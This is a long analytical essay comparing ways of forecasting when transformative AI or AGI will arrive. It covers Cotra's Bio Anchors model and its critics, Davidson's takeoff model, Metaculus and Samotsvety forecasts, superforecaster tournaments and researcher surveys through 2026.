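| Largest budget | $1 billion | $5.7 billion | $181 billion |
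| FLOP affordable | 4 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ |

In 2030 the training run would still need almost 7,000 times more computation than the largest budget could buy, but by 2040 the budget would just cover it. Anchors that require more computation are reached later, partly because Cotra did not expect anyone to spend more than about 1% of a country's GDP on training. Her combined forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

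The calculation assumes that someone trains one enormous system. Cotra thought it more likely that many AI systems would transform the economy together, as many inventions had in the industrial revolution. She saw reasons why the single-system date could be too late and reasons why it could be too early, so she used it as a central estimate.

### How little the median moved

A table in Karnofsky's 2021 essay listed the model's forecast alongside the survey of AI researchers and a forecast based on what Open Philanthropy called semi-informative priors. The latter uses only how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how much they have invested and the fact that they have not yet succeeded.

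| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | 50% year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 2060 | about 70% |
| Bio Anchors | over 10% | about 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | after 2100 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | over 10% | about 2060 | about two-thirds |

Writers have quoted the Bio Anchors median as anything from 2050 to 2055, but the choice makes little difference here. On Karnofsky's figures, a planner who replaced the survey with the model would have moved their median date, then almost 40 years away, by only five years. Karnofsky criticized researchers as forecasters, but his own median was the same as the survey's.

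Switching from the 2016 survey to Cotra's model would have made a planner who cared mainly about early arrival slightly less worried, because the survey gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and the model gave the same chance by 2031. Karnofsky mentioned that a differently worded survey question, about full automation of labour, had produced much later dates, but he left them out of the table. If he had included them, the model's forecast would have seemed far more urgent than the survey's.

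Karnofsky took some reassurance from finding that his probabilities were not far from the researchers' own. This agreement is good evidence only if the two forecasts were independent. The researchers answered in 2016, too early to have copied Cotra, but they could have known of older forecasts. Hans Moravec had used the growth of computing power to predict human-level AI as early as 1988, and Ray Kurzweil published a well-known date in 2001. Researchers who had such forecasts in mind would have been repeating a cruder version of Cotra's calculation. Nobody knows how many did, so the agreement should count for less than it would if two separate investigations had reached the same date.

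Both forecasts could also reflect the habit of naming a date a few decades away, which had worried Muehlhauser. Alexander found it suspicious that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, even though the anchors differed so much. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus also had a median of 2052, although they could have read her report. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, suggested that forecasts like Cotra's, whose median was 32 years away, could be explained by Platt's Law, which holds that people always forecast advanced AI for 30 years ahead.

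The evidence for this law is mixed. The researcher Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past predictions and found that it matched the law poorly. When he removed every prediction later than 2100, the match improved, with a median of 25 years. But Cotra thought her median could plausibly fall anywhere from about 2040 to about 2090, which left plenty of room for a sense of what seemed reasonable to influence her answer.

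### Yudkowsky's objections to the biological comparison

In December 2021, Yudkowsky raised Platt's Law in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, a long attack on the report. He rejected the whole idea of using the brain to estimate what AI would need. Moravec had forecast in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, once computers matched the brain's processing power. Computers reached his estimate of that power in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

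Cotra could reply that Moravec had counted only the computation for running an AI and left out training. Yudkowsky thought the problem was more fundamental. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use power in completely different ways, and he saw no reason to think they use computation in similar ways.

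Karnofsky answered that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systems reliably improved as they used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. In his view, computation met conditions like these. This is a good reason to measure progress in FLOP, but a weaker reason to expect human-level AI at any particular amount, because a steady trend can show that more computation helps without showing how much is enough.

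Yudkowsky also expected researchers to reach advanced AI by a method that nobody yet knew. Cotra had treated new methods as gradual reductions in the computation needed, and Yudkowsky tested that assumption on the past. He calculated that it implied algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006. If so, someone with 50 times as much computing power should have been able to match the AI of 2021 using only methods from before the deep learning boom, which he thought was plainly false.

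In the online discussion that followed, Mark Xu suggested that each method improves with more computation only up to a limit, and that new methods matter mainly because they raise that limit. If so, old methods could fail badly at modern tasks even though growth in computation had driven most of the progress. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, made a similar case by comparing the growth of two research inputs. The computation that researchers used had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few.

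Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, offered evidence from chess. A team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. A team with modern hardware could have won for less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on computation, so by this measure hardware had contributed much more than software. Christiano acknowledged that the result reverses for play at the 2015 level, which the old programs could hardly reach on any machine. The chess evidence therefore supports Cotra's method more strongly for short-range forecasts, where existing techniques still work, than for forecasts several decades ahead.

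Alexander (2026) returned to the dispute four years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and judged that Cotra had been mostly right about method. AI had improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation, and no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described had replaced deep learning. The strange anchors had done little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. A forecast from the brain alone, with a horizon of hours to days, would have produced almost the same date. Later modellers have also worked without Cotra's anchors. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, keeps the same trends in investment, prices and algorithms but takes the amount of computation needed from a separate method.

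But Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. He had argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected or because researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first happened.

### Cotra's update and Davidson's model

Less than two years after she circulated the report, Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) announced on the EA Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. A commenter on the announcement suggested adding the 15% figure to its title so that readers would not think they were safe until 2040.

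In the update, she gave most weight to a change in what AI would have to do. She had originally imagined AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting AI could help build AI that automated the rest of science. If the field were ten years from building an AI scientist, and AI made the work ten times faster, the field would need one year instead. AI might also learn to write code from short tasks with quick feedback, which made the lower-compute anchors more plausible.

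She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and AI systems had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters had predicted. She was unsure whether she had changed her mind by the right amount. A large revision would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to move slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she had heard far more criticism that her dates were too late than too early.

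The choice between model and survey began to matter at this point. AI Impacts was running a survey that same summer, and its respondents put the 50% year for HLMI at 2060, 20 years after Cotra's new median. Part of the gap arose because Cotra was forecasting a less demanding milestone, since an AI that automates AI research need not outdo people at every task. Cotra thought that in theory the earlier date should shift money towards AI risk and away from other problems such as pandemics. In practice, Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than it did, and it lacked people to find and assess grants, not money. She mainly expected to press people more urgently to work on AI safety.

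Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed the idea of AI speeding up AI research in a 2023 report. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. He explained in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that his framework assumes AI improves continuously as developers use more computation and improve their algorithms.

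In Cotra's model, algorithms and chips improve at rates she set in advance. Davidson made those rates depend on how much research people and machines are doing. In his model, each doubling of software research effort makes algorithms about 2.4 (2^1.25) times as efficient. AI that can do part of this research adds to the effort, which produces better AI that can do more of it. Investment also rises as companies see how much AI can earn.

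Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that, in the model, AI goes from 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years and becomes clearly superhuman less than a year later. By Alexander's account, adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

### The mistake about algorithms

Even 2043 now looks late to many forecasters. Alexander attributed most of the error in Bio Anchors to its estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI development, later estimated that they were becoming about three times as efficient each year.

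Cotra based her figure mainly on a single paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match a 2012 image-recognition system called AlexNet. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow task with a clear test. Later research suggested the opposite, finding that progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Even without this adjustment, her rate would have been much too slow, because halving every 16 months is a gain of only 1.7 times a year.

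Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and that it actually grew 10.7 times. He took the comparison from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), a revision of Davidson's model. However, Crox gives growth of about 2.5 times a year in Davidson's original model and about 12 times in Epoch's data. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the measured growth in physical computation alone, so he may have confused the two. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 support Crox's figure of 2.5, since her yearly gains from algorithms, prices and spending multiply to about that amount (1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41).

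The difference matters because the gap that AI developers had to close was so large. Alexander puts it at about 12 orders of magnitude. As an arithmetic illustration, at a constant rate of growth the time needed is 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year):

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
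| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 times | 11 | 2031 |

The rate of 2.5 also gives a result much closer to Cotra's published median than 3.6 does. Much of the difference comes from algorithms. In the earlier calculation for the 10³³ anchor, raising only the yearly algorithmic gain from 1.32 to 3 moves the date from 2040 to 2030.

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model to reach a date of 2030, but Alexander mentions only the first, which was to use Epoch's numbers. Epoch's growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then reduced the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Together, the two changes gave late 2028. After allowing for growth to slow, he arrived at an average of about 2030 across his scenarios, which ranged from 2026 to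 about 2035.

Crox called the first change uncontroversial and the second "more debatable". He acknowledged that the share of research AI can automate is hard to estimate from data, and put it between 1% and 10%. So the corrected date near 2030 still depends partly on one person's judgement of what current AI can do, which is the kind of judgement that compute models were supposed to replace. Epoch's growth figure is also less certain than it looks, because the efficiency of algorithms is much harder to measure than the amount of computation developers use. Some critics think Epoch has overestimated how much algorithms have improved.

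### Whether readers could have found the error earlier

Cotra was open about this weakness. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other major part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this passage in a critique of the report, but his main complaint was that the elaborate calculation depended on Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power. If computing power keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will be able to afford almost any method of building AI, however wasteful. He also mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image recognition.

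Alexander replied that a forecast can depend on a background assumption and still be informative, since the model shows when AI will arrive if the assumption holds. He now expects AI to reach human level before Moore's Law fails, which would make the main complaint irrelevant. But he thinks Nostalgebraist was right about the larger point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers its author has mostly guessed.

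Others questioned the same number. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when newer data suggested that it doubled every year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data than Cotra and also predicted faster progress than she had assumed. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a written model attracts useful criticism. Nobody could have found an equivalent mistake in a survey median. But the critics needed measurements that did not exist in 2020, and a foundation that used the model in its first two years would have had a date about as late as the survey's.

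Anyone could change Cotra's assumptions in a spreadsheet, but this did not reliably reveal which of them mattered. When Alexander tried it in 2022, he used the faster rate of algorithmic progress from the image-recognition paper, but he also slowed the fall in prices, cut the maximum budget to 0.1% of GDP and changed the weights on the anchors. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that his changes did not "really do much". Because some of them pushed the date earlier and others later, he could not see how much algorithms mattered by themselves.

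Hobbhahn also argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because she gave wide ranges for the amount of computation AI would need, but a single fixed value each for how fast algorithms improved and how fast prices fell. With a range of 1.3 to 3 for the yearly gain from algorithms, the 10³³ anchor alone would have given dates from about 2030 to 2040. A range like this would have raised her combined forecast's probability of transformative AI by 2031 above 10% and moved its median earlier than 2052.

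## The case for trusting forecasters over researchers

Even compute models depend on their authors' judgement, so a planner might do better to ask people who have already shown good judgement on other questions. On this view, forecasting is a skill in its own right, and a record of accurate predictions is a better reason to trust someone's AI timelines than a list of AI publications.

Much of the evidence for such a skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers to predict world events for a US government tournament. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, each year the project picked out the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together the following year. AI researchers rarely get this kind of test. They soon learn whether an experiment worked,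 but may wait decades to learn whether a forecast about human-level AI was accurate.

Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety, ranked the sources he would defer to on AI risk in a post for the group, Samotsvety (2022). He put people like Cotra first, because they had good judgement and had spent a lot of time on the subject. Samotsvety came next, then superforecasters, and then AI experts with good judgement who had thought about it less, though he was unsure how high to place them. He gave surveys of researchers little weight. He thought most AI experts had "incoherent and poor views" about very powerful AI, since they did not see forecasting it as part of their job. He admitted some bias towards his own group.

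Epoch AI quantified a similar preference. In a review of published forecasts, its staff rated how likely each group or person was to be well calibrated, and averaged the ratings into weights. Samotsvety received 0.40, Metaculus, the largest of the forecasting platforms, 0.23, and the 2022 AI Impacts survey 0.08. The personal forecasts of Cotra and Karnofsky shared the rest. Together, Samotsvety and Metaculus had almost eight times the weight of the survey, which covered 738 researchers. The weighted combination had a median of 2045, 14 years earlier than the survey's.

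### How Metaculus produces a date

Anyone can register on Metaculus and forecast. Users compete for points and sometimes prizes, but they do not bet money. They give a probability for an event or, if the question asks for a date, a probability curve over future years, and they can revise it until the question closes. Metaculus combines their answers into a "Community Prediction", which it describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If three users put the chance of an event at 20%, 60% and 80%, the unweighted median is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the first user dropped to 1%. The weighting matters on a question that has been open for years, because a forecast from 2020 should count for less than one from last week.

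The Community Prediction gives no extra weight to users with good records. Metaculus used to publish a second figure that did, but dropped it in November 2024. A planner who quotes the site's date is therefore relying on volunteers rather than proven forecasters. Lifland gave Metaculus little weight on AI partly for this reason. He also thought the scoring encouraged people to make shallow forecasts on many questions, and guessed that fewer than 20% of those forecasting AI had read the equivalent of one long report on AI risk.

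Metaculus has two questions on when AGI will arrive. Anthony (2020) opened the one with easier tests, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), followed in August. Both require a single system to pass every test, so a developer cannot qualify by combining separate programs that each pass one.

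| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of common-sense reading, and the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | High marks on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects |
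| Other abilities | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Solve programming problems and control a robot |

In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. The left-hand column follows the original version of the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. For the harder question, the conversation test comes from a copy on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and the other requirements come from a summary on Longterm Wiki.

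The easier question began as a response to researcher surveys. Its original text cited one survey in which the middle 50% of the probability ran from 2040 to well past 2100, and its author hoped that Metaculus users could narrow the range. Advisers had a more practical reason to use the site, because it offered a current figure on any day, while surveys came years apart and sometimes took almost two years to be published. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* counts the AGI question among the site's most cited.

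In 2020, forecasters put general AI about 50 years away. Their median estimate had moved to about 2040 by October 2022 and to 2031 by December 2024. An adviser who wanted the researchers' view that December had to use survey answers from October 2023.

### Two groups of proven forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of whom specialised in AI and others in subjects such as nuclear war or biological risks. Over four months and four stages, they discussed the questions in teams, revised their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the tournament's results on AI.

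FRI offered prizes for good written explanations. It also wanted to reward accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast for 2060 for decades, so for long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This gives them a reason to think carefully, though it could also draw them towards whatever they expect others to say.

One question asked when a single system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another avoided the difficulty of defining AGI by asking when Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. These were the median answers:

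| Group | 50% year for advanced AI | 5% and 95% years | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035 and 2120 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029 and 2097 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 | 2029 and 2100 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A planner who trusted the tournament's superforecasters over its AI experts would have used a median date 14 years later. However, only nine AI experts answered the first question, and only five answered the second. A comparison with researchers outside the tournament also suggests that the superforecasters expected slower progress. The 2022 AI Impacts survey had the same median as the superforecasters, 2060, but for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a much harder milestone than passing four tests.

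Samotsvety's members also had strong records, and a few were superforecasters, but they expected AI much sooner. In January 2023, eight of them forecast when an AI would pass an adversarial Turing test against a well-informed human with access to experts. Samotsvety (2023) reports an average chance of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, with a median date of 2041. Individual forecasts for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%.

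Other writers usually quote Epoch AI's figure of 28% for 2030. David Atkinson explained in the comments on the forum version of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) that he had fitted a curve to each member's answers and then taken the geometric mean of the odds across the curves. Samotsvety's own geometric mean of the odds, without the curves, was 30%, so most of the difference comes from the fitting. The choice also moved the median from 2041 to 2043.

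Samotsvety and the tournament superforecasters may differ partly because they were asked different questions. But both groups also answered one question with nearly the same wording, about AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world as much as replacing it would. In September 2022, Samotsvety put the chance of this within 20 years at 32%. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put it at 13% by 2070, almost 30 years after Samotsvety's deadline.

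How preferring forecasters to researchers affects the date therefore depends on which forecasters a planner chooses. In the winter of 2022–23, a planner who switched from the researchers' date of 2060 to a forecasters' date could have kept the same date by choosing the tournament or moved it about 20 years earlier by choosing Samotsvety. To justify either choice, the planner would have needed an opinion about AI or about what makes a forecaster reliable on this subject.

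### Todd's review of five groups

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, faced this choice in 2025 when he reviewed the forecasts for readers planning their careers. His review for the organization, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, compared the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving, a measure that suits career decisions better than the median.

| Group | When they answered | 25% year | Some of Todd's doubts |
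|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | They have reasons to exaggerate and have been too optimistic before |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | They lack forecasting expertise and gave inconsistent answers |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | 2027 | They seem unusually interested in AI |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | They know less about AI and answered before ChatGPT |
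| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | Their interest in AI may have influenced who took part |

Todd gave several reasons for discounting the researchers' dates. Some of their earlier forecasts for particular tasks, such as writing simple Python code, had already proved too late. He was also puzzled that they put full automation of labour so much later than HLMI. Two other answers were even less consistent. The researchers gave a 25% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by the early 2030s, but their median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%, even though a machine that can do every task can do AI research. Part of this gap may come from comparing an average of probability curves with a median answer.

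His other objection was that publishing AI papers and forecasting the field require different skills. A researcher can build a career on one type of algorithm without learning to judge broad trends or give well-calibrated probabilities.

The superforecasters were also inconsistent. After the tournament, their median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one. The AI experts were more inconsistent, with medians of 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. When asked directly, about 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it a chance of 50% or more by 2070. If inconsistency is a reason to discount the researchers, it is also a reason to discount the superforecasters.

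The dates in Todd's table are also hard to compare because the groups answered at different times. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus moved about nine years earlier. If the superforecasters had revised their dates by as much, their 25% year would have been in the late 2030s. Todd recognised this problem for both the superforecasters and the researchers, who he thought would probably have given earlier dates in 2025.

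The last three groups used different definitions of AGI, though he described them as using the same one. The tournament question left out the robotics test, and Samotsvety forecast only the Turing test. The superforecasters therefore gave a later date than Metaculus users for an easier milestone, so they disagreed by more than his table shows.

Todd put some weight on every group and concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, although many experts expected it to take much longer. He wrote that expert opinion could "neither rule out nor rule in AGI soon". He compared the situation to boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts think will explode, where the lack of consensus would be no reason to ignore the warning.

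The comparison is a good argument for taking early AGI seriously, but a passenger can avoid the risk by not flying. Someone who changes career to prepare for early AGI may give up years of other work, so they need to know more than that the danger is real. Todd preferred to reason "bottom up" from the trends driving AI progress, which he did in a separate article. Like the compute models, this approach let him show readers his assumptions, but he still had to judge how long each trend would last.

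### Interest in AI and the wording of questions

Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is close have more reason to spend time on questions about it. Samotsvety raised the same concern about its own members. The group's September 2022 post allows a rough check, because Lifland calculated separate results for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. Those five put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 26%, compared with 32% for all eleven forecasters, and the chance by 2100 at 77%, compared with 73%.

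Prior involvement in effective altruism therefore does not seem to explain Samotsvety's early dates. The check is weak, though, since it covers only five people, who had since joined the group and may have taken part in its weekly discussions of a report on AI risk. Choosing forecasters with no interest in AI would exclude many of the people who know the subject, because people mostly learn about AI when they find it important. Both problems are hard to avoid at once. Todd thought the superforecasters knew too little about AI, and he worried that Samotsvety had selected itself for believing that AI mattered.

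The wording of the questions makes the dates harder to use. Todd thought Metaculus's definition of general AI was too strict, because AI could do most remote jobs and still fail the robotics test. He also thought it was too loose, because AI could pass all the tests without being able to work independently for long periods or make scientific discoveries. A commenter on Samotsvety's 2023 forecast similarly argued that judges in a Turing test might still recognise an AI as a machine long after it had transformed the economy, while an AI that fooled them might have little economic effect because of regulation or cost. Samotsvety had anticipated the problem and told its members to interpret the definition "in spirit", which avoids silly results but may have led each member to forecast something slightly different.

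Strict wording also has drawbacks. The original version of the easier Metaculus question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, though other mathematics problems are acceptable. A developer that trains on a large part of the public internet may struggle to show that it kept to this limit, however good its system is at mathematics. Metaculus acknowledges that good questions are harder to write the further ahead they are set, because the writer has to anticipate more of what could happen.

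### Whether short-range skill carries over

The case for trusting forecasters also assumes that people who predict elections and wars well can predict AI well. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts in a subject. Misha Yagudin co-founded the forecasting group Samotsvety, so he had no obvious reason to play down forecasters' abilities. He and his co-author were almost certain that top forecasters beat the general public and simple statistical models. But they found few studies that compared top forecasters with experts, and in the best of these, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

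They also corrected a popular claim that superforecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts by 30%. In the study behind it, the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts had beaten the analysts' prediction market, partly because the method was better than a prediction market at combining forecasts. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, later acknowledged that it had no data on whether any individual superforecaster had been more accurate than any individual analyst in that study.

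Yagudin and his co-author thought expertise might matter more in machine learning than in politics, because a forecaster has to understand a trend in AI before extending it. They gave this only a 40% probability, but still suggested recruiting machine learning specialists who enjoyed forecasting and selecting the most accurate, who would have both kinds of skill.

Forecast length is another difficulty. Samotsvety says its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within 12 months, whereas its median for AGI was 18 years away. Forecasters may learn from feedback on short-term questions to avoid overconfidence, which should help at any range. But they may also learn to expect little change, since most dramatic events do not happen in any given year. This could mislead them about a technology that is improving quickly.

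According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed its tournament partly to find out whether the same people are accurate over short and long periods, but this will take until about 2050. So far, FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Planners therefore can't settle the disagreement by following whoever has predicted best.

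### How the Metaculus dates moved in 2025 and 2026

After falling for years, both Metaculus medians moved later during 2025. They moved earlier again in the second half of 2026.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
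| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The dashed cell marks a month for which Todd gave only the general AI figure. In the 11 months from July 2025 to June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved almost 14 months later, so users thought it was slightly further away at the end than at the start. By October 2026, the median date was less than a year away. According to The Decoder, the median had once been as early as January 2026, but the question was still open nine months after that date.

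The latest Metaculus figures also include a range for each question, from the date by which forecasters see a 25% chance of the milestone to the date by which they see a 75% chance. For general AI, the range runs from March 2028 to October 2036, much narrower than the range in the survey that the easier question was meant to improve on. For weakly general AI, it starts on 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The range can start in the past because the original rules date the milestone to the first public description of a qualifying system, even if the judges rule on it later. Some users may therefore think such a system already exists.

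The frequent updates had a drawback for advisers. Someone who looked up the forecast for general AI in December 2024 and again in October 2026 would have found nearly the same date, but someone who looked in October 2025 would have found a date more than two years later. Between June and October 2026, the median moved earlier by 27 months.

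## The case for giving researchers' later dates more weight

Advisers and funders who replaced the surveys with Metaculus or Samotsvety exchanged a broad sample of researchers for smaller groups of people who had chosen to think about AGI. This may have been a mistake, because people who already believe AGI is close are likely to make up a smaller share of a broad sample than of such groups. An elaborate model can also hide guesses, and a community that pays for its own forecasts may hear too little outside criticism. On this view, planners should have kept giving weight to the researchers' later dates.

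### How far apart the communities are

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, asked attendees when they expected AGI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. A few months later, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers gave much later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The dates in the most recent AI Impacts survey are between the two or far later than both, depending on the question.

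| Group | When they answered | What they dated | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Machines could do over 90% of 2025 job roles better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | HLMI: machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Full automation of labour: the same for every occupation | 2098 |
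| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |

Researchers' dates are later than safety leaders' by nine years for HLMI and 65 years for full automation. The leaders' question was worded more like the one on full automation, since both asked about whole jobs and used almost the same test of whether a machine could do them. But the leaders' question left out up to a tenth of all roles, and the hardest jobs to automate may account for many of the 65 years. Several leaders said that physical work had pushed their dates later, one of them by one to three years.

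Some of the gap may also come from the 14 months between the surveys. The HLMI date had moved earlier by five years over the previous 14 months, and another move of that size would have reduced the nine-year gap to four. But the Metaculus dates moved later during 2025, so researchers' dates may not have kept moving earlier.

The leaders also agreed much more than researchers do. The middle half of their 50% years ran from 2031 to 2036. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the equivalent range for full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120, according to a commenter who read it off a chart. Another reader attributed the difference to wording, because a question about "all" jobs leaves more room for doubt than one about 90% of them. The commenter thought it came mostly from who was surveyed.

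There are good reasons to distrust the choice of people. In the same discussion, titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, pointed out that anyone who thinks AGI is very far away has less reason to become an AI safety leader. People who worry about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would probably not attend such a summit. A commenter, Jan, complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one set of views, which he guessed made up about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. One of the organisers thought this was fair for an event on existential risk.

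Selection doesn't show that the leaders are wrong, though. Someone who studies AI closely and concludes that it will arrive soon may move into AI safety for that reason, so a group of safety leaders could be both self-selected and well informed. Early dates also appear outside this community. In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032. This is weaker support for the leaders' dates if the respondents had read the same forecasts as them.

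### What the 2026 panel forecast

The panel's date of 2050 is hard to compare with the others because of how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) worded its questions. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

The definition of AGI was demanding. A commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It could cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. HLMI is harder in some respects, since it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. But HLMI doesn't require the machine to be on sale or a majority of experts to accept that it qualifies. A panelist who expected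 AGI in 2045 and thought colleagues would take five years to accept it should have answered 2050.

The condition also makes the date look earlier than it is. The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. If it does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough forecast without the condition:

| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
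|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057, so a planner who quotes 2050 as the panel's even-odds date is about seven years too early. The 2057 date is approximate because it combines median answers to two questions. The same table gives a 20% chance by 2039, a span of 13 years. Karnofsky's minimum in 2016 was a 10% chance within 20 years, so even the later dates easily meet it.

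The panel also expected AI to change the world well before most of its members would call it AGI. FRI asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to an impact like that of agriculture and 11% to one like the rise of humans. That is a 35% chance of change at least as large as the agricultural revolution, one of Open Philanthropy's comparisons for transformative AI. A funder who cared about transformative AI would have learned more from this answer than from the date for AGI.

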